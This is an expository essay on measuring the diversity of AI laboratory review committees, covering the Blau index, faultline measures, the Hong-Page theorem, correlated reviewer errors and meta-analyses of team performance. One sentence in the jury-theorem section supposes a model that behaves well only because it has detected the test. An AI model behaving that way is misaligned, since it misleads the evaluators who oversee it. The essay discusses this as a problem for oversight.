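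The formula gets closer to what people usually mean by a varied team, but it requires another judgement about how far apart the fields are. Here, the distance between security and machine learning is set at 0.2. At 0.8, the committee's score would be 0.53 instead of 0.44. Freire and colleagues add that scholars still dispute the validity of the index.

### Faultlines

Each of these formulas measures one attribute at a time, so they can't show whether several attributes divide a group along the same line. Suppose the committee has five men and three women. If all five machine-learning researchers are men and the other three members are women, the committee splits into two groups, and no one in one group shares a profession or sex with anyone in the other. If three of the researchers and two of the other members are men, profession and sex divide the committee along different lines. The Blau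 index is 0.56 for profession and 0.47 for sex in both cases. In 1998, the management researchers Lau and Murnighan introduced the term "faultline" for a division like the one in the first case.

Thatcher, Jehn and Zanutto (2003), in *Cracks in Diversity Research*, developed the first measure of a faultline's strength, which they called Fau. As Lawrence and Zyphur (2009), in *Identifying Organizational Faultlines with Latent Class Cluster Analysis*, explain it, a researcher codes each attribute as a number and lists every way of dividing the group in two. There are 2^(*n* − 1) − 1 of these, or 127 for a committee of eight. For each division the researcher calculates

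Fau = Σ*ⱼ*Σ*ₖ* *nₖ*(*ȳⱼₖ* − *ȳⱼ*)² / Σ*ⱼ*Σ*ₖ*Σ*ᵢ*(*yᵢⱼₖ* − *ȳⱼ*)²

where *y* is a member's value, *j* is the attribute, *k* the subgroup, *i* the member, *nₖ* the size of the subgroup, and a bar marks a mean. The top line is the variation between subgroups and the bottom line is the total variation. The strongest division is the faultline. If profession counts only as machine learning or something else, the committee with two camps has a Fau of 1. The committee in which sex and profession cut across each other has a Fau of 0.50.

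Adding age makes the weights harder to justify. A common choice is to count ten years of age as equal to a difference in sex. Thatcher, Jehn and Zanutto accepted that such choices are highly subjective but thought them unavoidable. Glenz, Dilba and Meyer, who wrote software that calculates many of these measures, say that the usual weights "appear to be arbitrary". *Team Faultline Measures* likewise describes current measures as highly vulnerable to subjective weighting. Researchers can instead divide each numerical attribute by its standard deviation. This avoids choosing a weight by hand, but it doesn't show that a standard deviation of age matters as much as a difference in profession.

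Fau also allows only two subgroups, whereas a measure Meyer and Glenz proposed in 2013 allows more. It compares a member's average distance from the rest of their own subgroup, *a*, with their average distance from the nearest other subgroup, *b*. The member's "silhouette width" is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. The software searches for the grouping with the highest average width. In one of its worked examples, a team of six consists of two women in their early twenties, two men of about 40 and two men in their fifties, with each pair from a different ethnic group. The silhouette measure finds the three pairs and gives a strength of 0.81, while Fau groups the four men together and gives 0.77.

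Correlated attributes cause a subtler problem. In another of the software's examples, older team members have mostly worked at the company longer. When the calculation treats age and length of service as unrelated, this team has a much stronger faultline than a comparison team, 0.78 against 0.47. When it allows for the correlation, the team's score falls to 0.34 and the comparison team's barely changes, so the order reverses. A faultline score is therefore almost impossible to interpret without knowing the weights and how the calculation treated correlations.

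A large organisation can be divided in too many ways to check them all. Eighty people, for example, can be split into two groups in about 6 × 10²³ ways. Lawrence and Zyphur instead used latent class cluster analysis, a statistical method that estimates which hidden groups best explain the pattern of attributes. In one large organisation they found five groups, and people had more work contacts within their own group than outside it, which is some evidence that the method identified real social divisions.

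But a faultline in a team's make-up doesn't always affect how people behave. *Working Across Faultlines* (Straube and Kauffeld, 2021) coded conversations in 29 company meetings. The strength of the faultlines, based on members' work-related attributes, made no difference to how much information crossed between subgroups, though meetings with more interaction across subgroups tended to produce better action plans. The sample is small, but *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues), which combined 168 studies covering 24,953 teams, points in a similar direction. Dormant faultlines, which exist whether or not anyone notices them, went along with more conflict but had no direct relationship with performance. Much depended on whether the faultlines became active. A high Fau for a laboratory's approval committee would therefore be a reason to watch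 how its members work together, but it wouldn't prove that there is a problem.

### An index for AI conferences

The index of Freire and colleagues is the best-known attempt to build a diversity score for AI in particular, and it measures conferences, not laboratories. It combines three attributes (gender, country, and type of employer) across three roles (authors, keynote speakers and organisers). For gender and employer, it averages Pielou's evenness over the roles. For country it averages Shannon entropy, so that a larger number of countries raises the score, and divides the result by 3.5. The overall Conference Diversity Index is the average of the three:

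CDI = (gender + country/3.5 + employer)/3.

The researchers applied the index to three conferences from 2017 to 2020, using a random tenth of the papers. They guessed gender partly from names and took people's countries from their employers' addresses. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, scored 0.89 for gender in 2019, although only 16.6% of the sampled authors were women. Women made up 52% of the organisers and 43% of the keynote speakers, and each of the three groups counted for a third of the score. There were probably seven keynote speakers, three of them women, so seven people had as much influence on the score as all the sampled authors.

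Evenness can also be fairly high for unbalanced groups. A group with 16.6% women scores 0.65 out of 1. Freire and colleagues advise organisers to concentrate on any index below 0.5, but a conference could reach 0.5 for gender with 11% women in every role. Evenness is zero whenever a role has only one gender, whether men or women. The keynote speakers at RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, were all men in 2017 and all women in 2019, and both groups scored zero.

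The country score has the opposite fault, since seven speakers from seven countries would score only 0.56. It divides Shannon entropy by 3.5, a value near the top of the usual range in ecology, so a score of 1 takes about 33 equally represented countries. The researchers suspect that this scaling may be too harsh.

Combining the scores into an overall index hides further information. NeurIPS scored 0.19 for country in 2019, but its gender and employer scores raise the overall index to 0.60, above the level the researchers call acceptable. The overall index also doesn't show that they found nobody from the 46 least developed countries at any of the conferences. The published results also contain an error. The 2019 gender score for ICML, another large machine-learning conference, is listed as 0.63, but the percentages in the same table give about 0.80.

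The European Commission's research centre turned the index into a public website, divinAI. After a year, Hupont, Gómez and colleagues (2022) reported in *Monitoring Diversity of AI Conferences* that the project's own team had entered most of the data because conference organisers had little incentive to do so. They also asked whether simple percentages might be easier to understand. For gender they surely are, since "one author in six is a woman" is clearer than an index value of 0.65. An index is more useful when the data cover dozens of countries.

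*Diversity in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Gomez, Porcaro and colleagues, 2024), the project's largest analysis, covered seven conferences from 2007 to 2023. Overall scores were still low but had improved slightly. RecSys scored highest, while NeurIPS and ICML, the conferences closest to the work of frontier laboratories, scored lower. The European Commission's *Diversity in AI* (2025) still listed the project in October 2025.

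A laboratory could use the same formula, with the people who train, evaluate and approve its models as the three roles. It would do better to publish a separate score for each role, because in an average, the high score of a very mixed pool of raters could offset the low score of an approval committee of eight people with the same background.

### Criticisms and replies

The most basic criticism is that whoever draws the categories largely determines the score. If the laboratory counts security as part of computing, the eight-person committee has six computing specialists, a biologist and a lawyer, and its Blau index is 0.41. If it counts the five researchers' specialities separately, each member of the same committee has a separate category and the index is 0.875. Defenders can reply that the laboratory should choose categories that suit the committee's task before anyone calculates a score.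 To judge tests of biological risk, for example, it matters whether someone has worked with pathogens, and two kinds of machine-learning researcher may well belong in one category. Publishing the raw counts also lets outsiders regroup them.

Harrison and Klein object more strongly to adding up indices for different attributes. A standard deviation for opinions and a Blau index for professions have no common unit. Even two Blau indices, such as those for sex and race, needn't rise and fall together, so they don't measure a single underlying "diversity". A total of unrelated things might still be defensible if they share a scale, as items on a shopping bill do through their prices. The attributes in an overall diversity score have no such scale, so its designer chooses their weights, equal or otherwise, and the score can conceal which attribute has an effect. It is safer to report the attributes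 separately unless a theory justifies the total.

Separate scores for each attribute still don't show how the attributes combine. Harrison and Klein point out that six White men and two Black women get the same scores for race and sex as six Black women and two White men. The two teams would probably work very differently. Lawrence and Zyphur connect this with sociologists' work on intersectionality, which holds that race and gender jointly shape a person's experience and can't simply be added together.

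Using combined categories such as "male biologist" partly solves this problem. For the invented committee, the Blau index is then 0.56 when sex and profession coincide and 0.75 when they cut across each other, so it distinguishes the two cases. But the categories soon outnumber the members, since two sexes, four professions and three age groups make 24 categories for eight people. Almost everyone ends up in a category of their own, so nearly any committee would score close to the maximum.

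For the better-decisions argument, the most serious doubt is about construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is named after. A laboratory that counts nationalities to find out whether its evaluators think differently is using identity as a proxy for thought. Harrison and Klein recommend checking such a proxy inside the teams before relying on it. If age is supposed to stand for knowledge, for example, the check is whether older and younger members of the same team actually know different things. They found it remarkable how seldom researchers had made such checks, and warned that the proxy could fail for every type of difference.

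Asking members how diverse their team feels is a poor way to measure differences in belief, because they often don't know what their colleagues believe and tend to overestimate how similar they are. Researchers can instead compare members' judgements on the same cases, although this takes much more work than reading a personnel file. Sex and race are still the right things to count when the concern is fairness.

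Once a diversity index becomes a target, a company can easily raise its score. In a team of eight machine-learning researchers, replacing one with a lawyer raises the Blau index from 0 to 0.22. Replacing another with a biologist adds 0.19, and replacing a third with a security specialist adds 0.16. The first replacement brings the largest gain, and the index would rise by the same amount if the lawyer had never seen a test result and had no vote.

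Public attention may also go to the wrong groups. *Group Size and Its Impact on Diversity-Related Perceptions and Hiring Decisions*, which combines experiments with data on the boards of 1,500 large American companies, found that decision-makers neglect uniformity in small groups and work harder to diversify large ones. This is probably because a large uniform group looks worse and invites more criticism. If the same happens at AI laboratories, an advisory council of twenty would get outside appointments while the four people who approve a model stayed the same. A diversity target is harder to game if the company also reports who can vote, who can delay a release and who sees the full test results, though the company could still appoint people it expects to agree with it.

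Laboratories usually publish an index instead of the counts to protect privacy, but in a small group readers can work out the counts from the index. Someone who knows that the committee has eight members and a Blau index of 0.5625 can work out that its professions divide into five, one, one and one, because no other division of eight people gives that number. If the laboratory also publishes sex by profession, it reveals the biologist's sex. Rounding helps a little. Pooling several committees over several years protects people better and makes the figure less sensitive to a single appointment, but a pooled figure can't show who sat on the committee that approved a particular model.

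## When differences between reviewers make their errors independent

Diversity improves a committee's judgement only by making its members' errors less correlated. A committee that scores well on every diversity index can still make the same mistakes as one whose members are nearly identical.

How much a low correlation helps depends on the task. Reviewers may average numerical estimates, vote yes or no, or search for faults. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, the philosopher Hein Duijf draws much the same distinction and warns against applying results from one kind of task to another.

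### Averaging estimates

Suppose three evaluators estimate how many of 100 dangerous requests a model will answer. They say 10, 20 and 60, and the true number is 40. Their average is 30, which is off by 10, while their individual estimates are off by 30, 20 and 20.

A short piece of algebra shows where the gain comes from. Call an estimate *s*, the group's average *c* and the truth *θ*. Each person's error has two parts:

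*s* − *θ* = (*s* − *c*) + (*c* − *θ*).

Squaring both sides gives (*s* − *c*)² + 2(*s* − *c*)(*c* − *θ*) + (*c* − *θ*)² on the right. Averaged over the group, the middle term is zero, because the estimates above the group's average exactly balance those below it. Rearranging what is left gives

(*c* − *θ*)² = mean of (*s* − *θ*)² − mean of (*s* − *c*)².

The group's squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their estimates. For the three evaluators, the mean squared error is (900 + 400 + 400)/3 = 566.7 and the variance is (400 + 100 + 900)/3 = 466.7. The difference is 100, the square of the group's error of 10.

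The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page call this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows that the theorem does not imply that a group should seek as much disagreement as it can, because the same estimates determine both the variance and the mean squared error. If the evaluator who said 20 had said 0, the variance would rise from 466.7 to 688.9, but the mean squared error would rise by more, to 966.7, so the group's squared error would increase from 100 to 277.8. Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page mistakenly drew that conclusion, and a later book in which Page warned against picking the three people who disagree most.

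The average did well in the original example because some estimates were too high and others too low. If the evaluators had said 10, 20 and 30, their average of 20 would have been worse than the best individual estimate. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between people but leaves any error they all share.

### Voting yes or no

The classic result on voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. (The simplest version assumes an odd number of equally accurate voters.)

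If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (30.9%), exactly four (36.0%) and all five (16.8%).

Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that when independent reviewers are each wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If five such reviewers are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Someone who is usually right can still be wrong more often than right on a particular type of case, such as a model that behaves well only because it has detected the test.

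The gain from majority voting shrinks as reviewers' errors become more correlated. If the five reviewers always vote the same way, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer. If they vote the same way on half of all cases and independently on the rest, the majority is right 77% of the time.

Shared evidence is one cause of such correlation, and Duijf simulated its effect with teams of nine. Each member consulted five of the 13 or 17 available sources and sided with the majority of them. The expert team had the nine individuals with the best sources, while members of the diverse teams shared as few sources as possible. The diverse teams did better when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average, but the expert team did better at 55% and 60%, where the weakest sources were no better than a coin toss.

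The experts relied on so many of the same sources that nine of them together did at most 1.7 percentage points better than the best individual. Letting members share their evidence instead of just their opinions rarely changed which team won. The simulation suggests that reviewers should look at different tests if most of the available ones are informative, but that it is better for everyone to rely on the few good ones if many are worthless. It can't show how reliable the evidence at an AI laboratory is.

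### Searching for faults

When a group searches for faults, it can be enough for one reviewer to spot each one. Suppose five reviewers each have a 30% chance of spotting a fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the group catches it 83% of the time. If they all notice and overlook the same things, the group catches it 30% of the time.

Reviewers who specialise in different kinds of fault can find more in total than reviewers whose findings are independent. Three reviewers who each find 30% of a model's faults will together find 30% if they all find the same ones, 66% if their findings are unrelated, and 90% if no two find the same fault. To reach 90%, a company has to choose reviewers for their different skills rather than hire three good ones at random.

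People can also build on one another's partial findings. *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) attributes the gains in problem solving to combining tools rather than spreading risk. For instance, one reviewer might get a model to reveal part of a dangerous procedure, and a chemist might recognise which step is missing.

AI systems that repair software show the same effect. In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (2024), ten different AI agents together resolved about twice as many distinct software issues as the average agent did alone. Ten runs of a single agent resolved fewer than the ten different agents did together.

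These figures assume that the group acts if any one reviewer finds the fault. If the five reviewers instead vote on whether the fault exists, and everyone who missed it votes no, the majority will recognise it only 16% of the time. Voting therefore discards most of the reviewers' discoveries, even though the reviewers are as varied as before.

Letting any one reviewer block a release increases the chance of blocking a sound model. If each of five independent reviewers has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%. It is usually sensible to let one reviewer's finding trigger a further test, so that the group doesn't have to choose between ignoring the finding and accepting it on trust.

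### How many reviewers a group is worth

The effective number of reviewers is how many fully independent reviewers would be worth as much as a given group whose errors are correlated. Suppose that *n* reviewers make estimates that are right on average, that the variance of each reviewer's error is *σ*², and that the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *r*. The variance of the group's average is then

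*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

With *m* independent reviewers it would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Eight reviewers are equivalent to 4.7 independent ones if the correlation between their errors is 0.1, but to only 1.8 if it is 0.5. Adding reviewers can't make up for a high correlation, because the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, even eight hundred reviewers would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one neighbourhood.

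The table shows how correlated errors affect a group of five reviewers in each task. It assumes that the reviewers all make the same judgment on a share *r* of cases and judge independently on the rest, so the correlation between their errors is *r*.

| Five reviewers | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of their average, compared with one reviewer's | 45% | 53% | 77% | 100% |
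| Majority is right (each right 70% of the time) | 84% | 82% | 77% | 70% |
| At least one spots the fault (each spots it 30% of the time) | 83% | 78% | 57% | 30% |

Correlated errors reduce the gain from extra reviewers most when the reviewers are searching for faults. A correlation of 0.5 removes half of the gain from having five reviewers, so in a search they miss a fault 43% of the time instead of 17%.

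The formula is exact for averages but only a guide for votes and searches, where the pattern of errors matters as well as their correlation. Suppose reviewers find some cases easy and are nearly all misled by others. Under a standard statistical model of this, the beta-binomial, the majority is right 72% of the time at a correlation of 0.5, rather than 77%, so voting loses nearly all its benefit. AI evaluation may well be closer to this case, since a well-hidden fault is hard for everyone to find.

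### Estimating the correlation from past verdicts

With enough past cases whose right answers are known, the correlation is easy to calculate. Suppose two reviewers have each judged 200 cases and each got 40 wrong, an error rate of 20%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 8 of the cases. If both were in fact wrong on 24, or 12%, the correlation is

*r* = (0.12 − 0.2²)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

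A committee of eight has 28 pairs of members, and the effective number of independent reviewers is calculated from the average correlation between errors across those pairs. Calculating it separately for missed dangers and false alarms is useful because reviewers may raise different false alarms and still miss the same dangers.

Measuring how correlated reviewers' errors are requires knowing which verdicts were wrong. The rate at which reviewers agree is not enough, since two independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of cases, mostly because both are right.

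For the most serious risks, nobody finds out whether the reviewers were right. If a company holds a model back, it never learns whether the model would have helped someone make a pathogen. If it releases the model and nothing happens, the reviewers may have been right or lucky, or an attack may still be in preparation. Such events are also so rare that a long run of releases might include none.

Even if every case were resolved, there might be too few to measure the correlation between reviewers' errors precisely. Suppose a committee has scored 20 past models and the measured correlation is 0.1. For a single pair of reviewers, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.36 to 0.52. Averaging over all the pairs narrows this only somewhat, because every pair judged the same 20 models. Eight reviewers would be worth eight independent ones if the correlation were zero, but only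 1.7 if it were 0.52.

Independence is also harder to judge in searches, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find. Suppose two reviewers each report 30 faults, and 9 of them are the same. If the model has 100 faults, independent reviewers would be expected to share 9. If it has 300, they would share only about 3, so these two reviewers have similar blind spots.

A company can get around this by planting faults in a test model and recording who finds them, since it then knows the total and can create as many cases as it can afford. But people can only plant faults they have thought of, and the correlation between reviewers' errors could be much higher for faults that nobody has imagined. Planted faults therefore give better evidence that a committee has shared blind spots than that it has none.

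### The Hong and Page theorem

So far the reviewers have been equally able. It is harder to decide whether a company should accept less able people to get more variety. Hong and Page (2004) gave the best-known argument that it sometimes should, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their example, an organisation tests 1,000 applicants and can hire either the top scorers or 20 people at random.

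They started with a computer simulation of a search for a high value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A "problem solver" is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as (1, 4, 11). It tries each step in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none of its steps does. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck, and the search ends when all of them are stuck at the same point.

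A group of ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of 94.5, while a group of the ten best individual solvers reached 92.6. The best solvers had similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. Choosing at random also sacrificed very little individual ability. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3, a smaller gap than any real pool of job applicants is likely to have.

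Hong and Page then proved a theorem to explain the result. It has four main assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- At any solution other than the best, at least one solver in the pool will move to a different one.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

The same solver can be drawn more than once. With probability one, there are then two numbers, a smaller *N*₁ and a larger *N*, such that *N*₁ solvers drawn at random outperform the best *N*₁ out of another *N* drawn at random. The proof uses large values for both numbers. A big enough random group will contain every solver needed to reach the best solution. In a big enough second draw, the single best solver comes up so often that the top *N*₁ are all copies of it, and they all get stuck in the same places.

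### Objections and replies

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. She first pointed out an error in the theorem. Suppose two mediocre solutions have exactly the same value, and the solvers only move back and forth between them. The third assumption holds, because some solver will always move, but nobody reaches the best solution, so the theorem fails.

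Her main complaint was that the repaired theorem is trivial. In her example, the pool has six solvers, one for each face of a die, and each throw picks one. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, while the best fifty from 10,000 throws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best one. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with one of its members, and the pool wins because the assumptions guarantee that it can always solve the problem. An employer can't hire fifty people from six applicants, and fifty real people would divide up the work rather than all do the same part.

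The economist Daniel Kuehn defended the theorem in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calling Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant and arguing that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. He proposed a simple tie-breaking rule to fix the error about equal values. Romaniega answers that such a rule would only choose between the two mediocre solutions and wouldn't lead to the best one. Assuming that somebody can always improve on the current solution does fix the error, but that assumption itself ensures that the whole pool succeeds, which was Thompson's point.

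Romaniega adds that the random group will almost certainly include the best solver, so the theorem doesn't show that a group can do without its ablest member. He also constructs a rival theorem in which members can disagree and reach deadlock. In it, a less varied, more able group outperforms the varied one if even one member of the varied group makes a single solution worse. He claims only that the choice of assumptions determines the result, not that his theorem describes society. The critics have the stronger argument about the original theorem. It is true once repaired, but it doesn't help an employer decide whether to hire the top 20 of 1,000 applicants or 20 at random.

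The simulation holds up better. Grim, Singer and colleagues reran it with groups of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

Thompson had also replicated the result, but credited it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. The groups she built to have the highest possible diversity scores did worse than a typical random group. Kuehn conceded that her discussion of randomness was valuable. Grim and colleagues traced the problem to the diversity score, which compares the lists position by position and so treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, even though they contain the same steps. Groups chosen to cover as many different step lengths as possible clearly beat the random groups. The philosopher Daniel Singer makes the same case in a separate 2019 article. Variety does explain the result,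 then, but only when the score measures the kind of variety the task requires.

Grim and colleagues objected instead that the "best" solvers in the simulation aren't experts. Because the values are random, a solver that does well on one circle is no more likely than any other to do well on the next, so the top scorers are merely lucky. They made neighbouring points more alike, so that skill carried over from one problem to another. Once the points were similar enough, groups of top performers won, though narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one comparison). Random groups regained the lead when solvers could choose from a wider range of steps, and did better still when everyone searched at once and continued from the best point found. Mixed groups of top performers and random solvers often beat both.

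Reijula and Kuorikoski, who also replicated the work, are more sceptical. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* they accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability but conclude that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does. Duijf cites a proof by the economist John Weymark that the models don't apply to choices between two options, so they don't cover a vote on whether to release an AI system.

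People often omit these limits when they cite the work. For example, *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) says Hong and Page proved that cognitively diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on sufficiently difficult problems.

### Competent people whose errors differ

Hong and Page model only cognitive diversity, which they call functional diversity. They think it may be linked to differences in ethnicity, culture and training, but experiments on real groups are needed to show how strong that link is. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that mixing different models in groups of AI systems helped on average because it produced more distinct first answers, and that it had no further effect once the researchers accounted for those answers.

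The mathematics still supports the claim that variety helps among competent people whose errors differ, which is narrower than the slogan that diversity trumps ability. Suppose a company has one evaluator, whose estimates are typically off by 10 points, and plans to average them with a second person's. A colleague with the same training is just as accurate, but the two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.8, so averaging reduces the typical error only to 9.5. An outsider who is typically off by 12, but whose errors are unrelated to the first evaluator's, reduces it to 7.8, so in this case the less accurate person is the better appointment.

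Averaging in a novice whose errors are also unrelated but are typically 20 points would raise the typical error to 11.2, which is worse than having no second opinion. Giving the novice's estimate a fifth of the weight would instead lower the typical error to 8.9. But to set that weight, the company would need to know how accurate each person is, and for rare and unresolved risks, accuracy is as hard to measure as the correlation.

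## What experiments and meta-analyses find about mixed and uniform groups

On average, mixed work teams perform almost exactly as well as uniform ones. Some experiments find that mixed groups examine evidence more carefully, but it is less clear that they reach better decisions. Both results are consistent with the mathematics of independent errors, because researchers who study real teams usually record members' sex, age or job function and rarely check whether the members make different errors.

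### The average team

Most of the evidence consists of correlations between a team's diversity, often measured by the Blau index, and its performance, such as its sales or a manager's rating. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. A meta-analysis pools the correlations from many studies.

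*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the largest meta-analysis. A journal accepted the researchers' hypotheses and methods before they began collecting data systematically, which made it harder to choose methods that gave a welcome answer. They searched in 13 languages and included 615 reports and 2,638 correlations. The table shows their averages beside those of two earlier meta-analyses, by Joshi and Roh (2009) and van Dijk and co-authors (2012). The categories don't match exactly. For example, Joshi and Roh classify education as job-related, while Wallrich and colleagues classify it as cognitive.

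| Meta-analysis | Studies or reports | Correlations | Demographic | Job-related | Cognitive or deep-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and Roh | 39 | 117 | −0.03 | 0.04 | – |
| Van Dijk and co-authors | 146 | 612 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Wallrich and colleagues | 615 | 2,638 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Wallrich and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.024 between team diversity and performance across all types of diversity. This is statistically distinguishable from zero but far below 0.1, the minimum they had set in advance for a substantial correlation. If diversity and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.024 means that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams will perform better about 50.8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, it would do so 53% of the time.

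Managers would not notice a difference that small in everyday work, but it could matter where mistakes are very harmful. If half of all review committees were mixed, and the mixed ones caught 82% of dangerous faults while the uniform ones caught 80%, the correlation would be about 0.025. A laboratory might well want to catch those two extra faults in every hundred.

The true correlation also varies a lot around the average. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that it lies between −0.17 and 0.22 in 80% of settings. The more diverse of two teams would do better 45% of the time at the low end of that range and 57% of the time at the high end.

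None of the factors that the researchers had planned to test accounted for even 5% of the variation. The correlation between diversity and performance was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for others, and the gap between creative and other outcomes was similar. Cognitive and job-related diversity had a more positive link with performance when tasks were complex, but demographic diversity didn't. How closely members had to work together made no clear difference.

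Differences in degree subject, job function and nationality had small positive correlations with performance, while differences in age, ethnicity, level of education and values had no correlation that the researchers could distinguish from zero. They suggest that the first three reflect distinct bodies of knowledge, while the others mostly reflect social identity. Gender differences also had a small positive correlation, which doesn't fit this pattern. The researchers guess that employers who hire more women are making better use of the available talent. Only 9% of the demographic correlations concerned race or ethnicity, so the evidence on those is fairly limited.

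Joshi and Roh found that gender and ethnic diversity had a more negative effect in sectors with a uniform workforce. The same could be true of AI laboratories, if women are only about a fifth of their technical staff. But Wallrich and colleagues caution that early meta-analyses tested many such factors on few studies, so many of these findings may be false.

Some results also seem to go unpublished. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the expected number of significant negative correlations for demographic diversity were published, so the average of 0.01 may be slightly too high. Articles whose main hypothesis concerned diversity also reported stronger links than articles that mentioned it in passing, so reading only articles focused on diversity would give too favourable an impression.

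### Correlation and cause

Diversity and company performance can be positively correlated even if diversity has no effect. A profitable company can afford to recruit more widely, and a well-run company may both hire fairly and finish its projects on time. Conversely, if companies in trouble tend to bring in outsiders, mixed teams will look worse than they are.

Most of the studies that Wallrich and colleagues pooled measured diversity and performance at the same time, or measured performance a year later. Experiments were rare and mostly used artificial laboratory tasks, though their results didn't differ significantly from those of the other studies. One exception was a field experiment by Hoogendoorn and co-authors in which student teams started real companies. Teams with more varied cognitive abilities outperformed the others, whatever their average ability.

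Wallrich and colleagues argue that the lack of a substantial correlation is still informative, because a strong effect would normally produce one. This is convincing for strong effects on the outcomes that companies usually measure, but less so for an effect on the quality of a few important decisions. Top management teams supplied 43% of the data, and a company's results depend on interest rates, competitors and luck as well as its executives' judgement. The correlation with companies' financial performance was only 0.011.

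The best-known claims about diversity concern profits. The consulting firm McKinsey has published four reports since 2015 that link the diversity of a company's executives to its profit margin. The latest covers 1,265 companies in 23 countries, according to *Ovatko vastuullisuuden tutkijat vastuullisia omasta tutkimuksestaan* (Ikaheimo, 2024).

In *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, Green and Hand (2024) tried to reproduce McKinsey's result for racial and ethnic diversity with large American companies in the S&P 500. They used McKinsey's own measure, a version of the Blau index, and found no statistically significant relationship with profit margins, sales growth or returns to shareholders. They also criticize McKinsey for comparing executives' diversity with profits from the preceding years, which could at most show that profitable companies go on to have more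 diverse executives.

McKinsey acknowledges the problem of causation in its reports. But Hand and Green (2021) point out in *Does Diversity Deliver Better Firm Financial Performance* that Vivian Hunt, a co-author of the reports, has said publicly that companies pursue diversity because it is "driving real business results". *Discernment matters even more* (2024) accuses the firm of doubling down in its fourth report after critics identified basic errors in the first three.

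Green and Hand's study wasn't an exact replication. In Legal Insurrection's *Study Challenges Claim That Business Benefits From “Diversity”*, Green says McKinsey's use of companies from other countries, or a different way of classifying executives' ethnicity, might explain the disagreement. He couldn't check because McKinsey hadn't shared its data. With about 500 companies, a correlation must reach roughly 0.09 to be statistically significant, so Green and Hand's result can't rule out one as small as 0.011, but it is evidence against a large effect in American companies.

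Research on company boards shows why profits may be the wrong measure of diversity's effects. In a 2009 study of nearly 2,000 American companies, the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira found that women directors missed fewer meetings than men, and that men's attendance was better on boards with more women. Women were also more likely to join the committees that monitor management, and boards with more women were quicker to replace a chief executive when the share price did badly.

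In simple comparisons, companies with more women on the board were worth more. But when Adams and Ferreira accounted for lasting differences between companies and for reverse causation, the average effect of having more women on the board was negative for performance. The harm was concentrated in companies that shareholders already controlled tightly, where extra monitoring may have been excessive. Similarly, a board that monitors an AI laboratory more strictly could delay a profitable release while overseeing the laboratory properly.

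### Mixed and all-White juries

Experimenters can avoid the problem of causation by deciding who joins which group. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) assembled 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan, mostly from people who had come for real jury duty. Fourteen juries were all White, and fifteen had four White members and two Black members. Each jury watched a 30-minute video of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, then had up to an hour to agree on a verdict.

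| Average per jury | Mixed | All White |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 50.7 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| Case facts raised, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |

The all-White juries made a factual error about every five minutes, and the mixed juries about every twelve. Most of the improvement came from the White jurors, who on average each raised 5.3 new facts in mixed juries and 4.3 in all-White ones. After jurors had seen who was on their jury, but before anyone had spoken, 34% of White members of mixed juries privately favoured a guilty verdict, compared with 51% in all-White juries.

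So the mixed juries' advantage didn't come mainly from Black jurors knowing things that White jurors didn't. Sommers suggests that White jurors paid closer attention because they wanted to avoid prejudice, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

Sommers's jury study also couldn't show whether mixed juries reached better verdicts. Only one jury convicted, while 16 acquitted and 12 failed to agree, so the verdicts varied too little for a useful comparison. The people who coded the videos could also see each jury's racial make-up, although they didn't know what Sommers expected to find.

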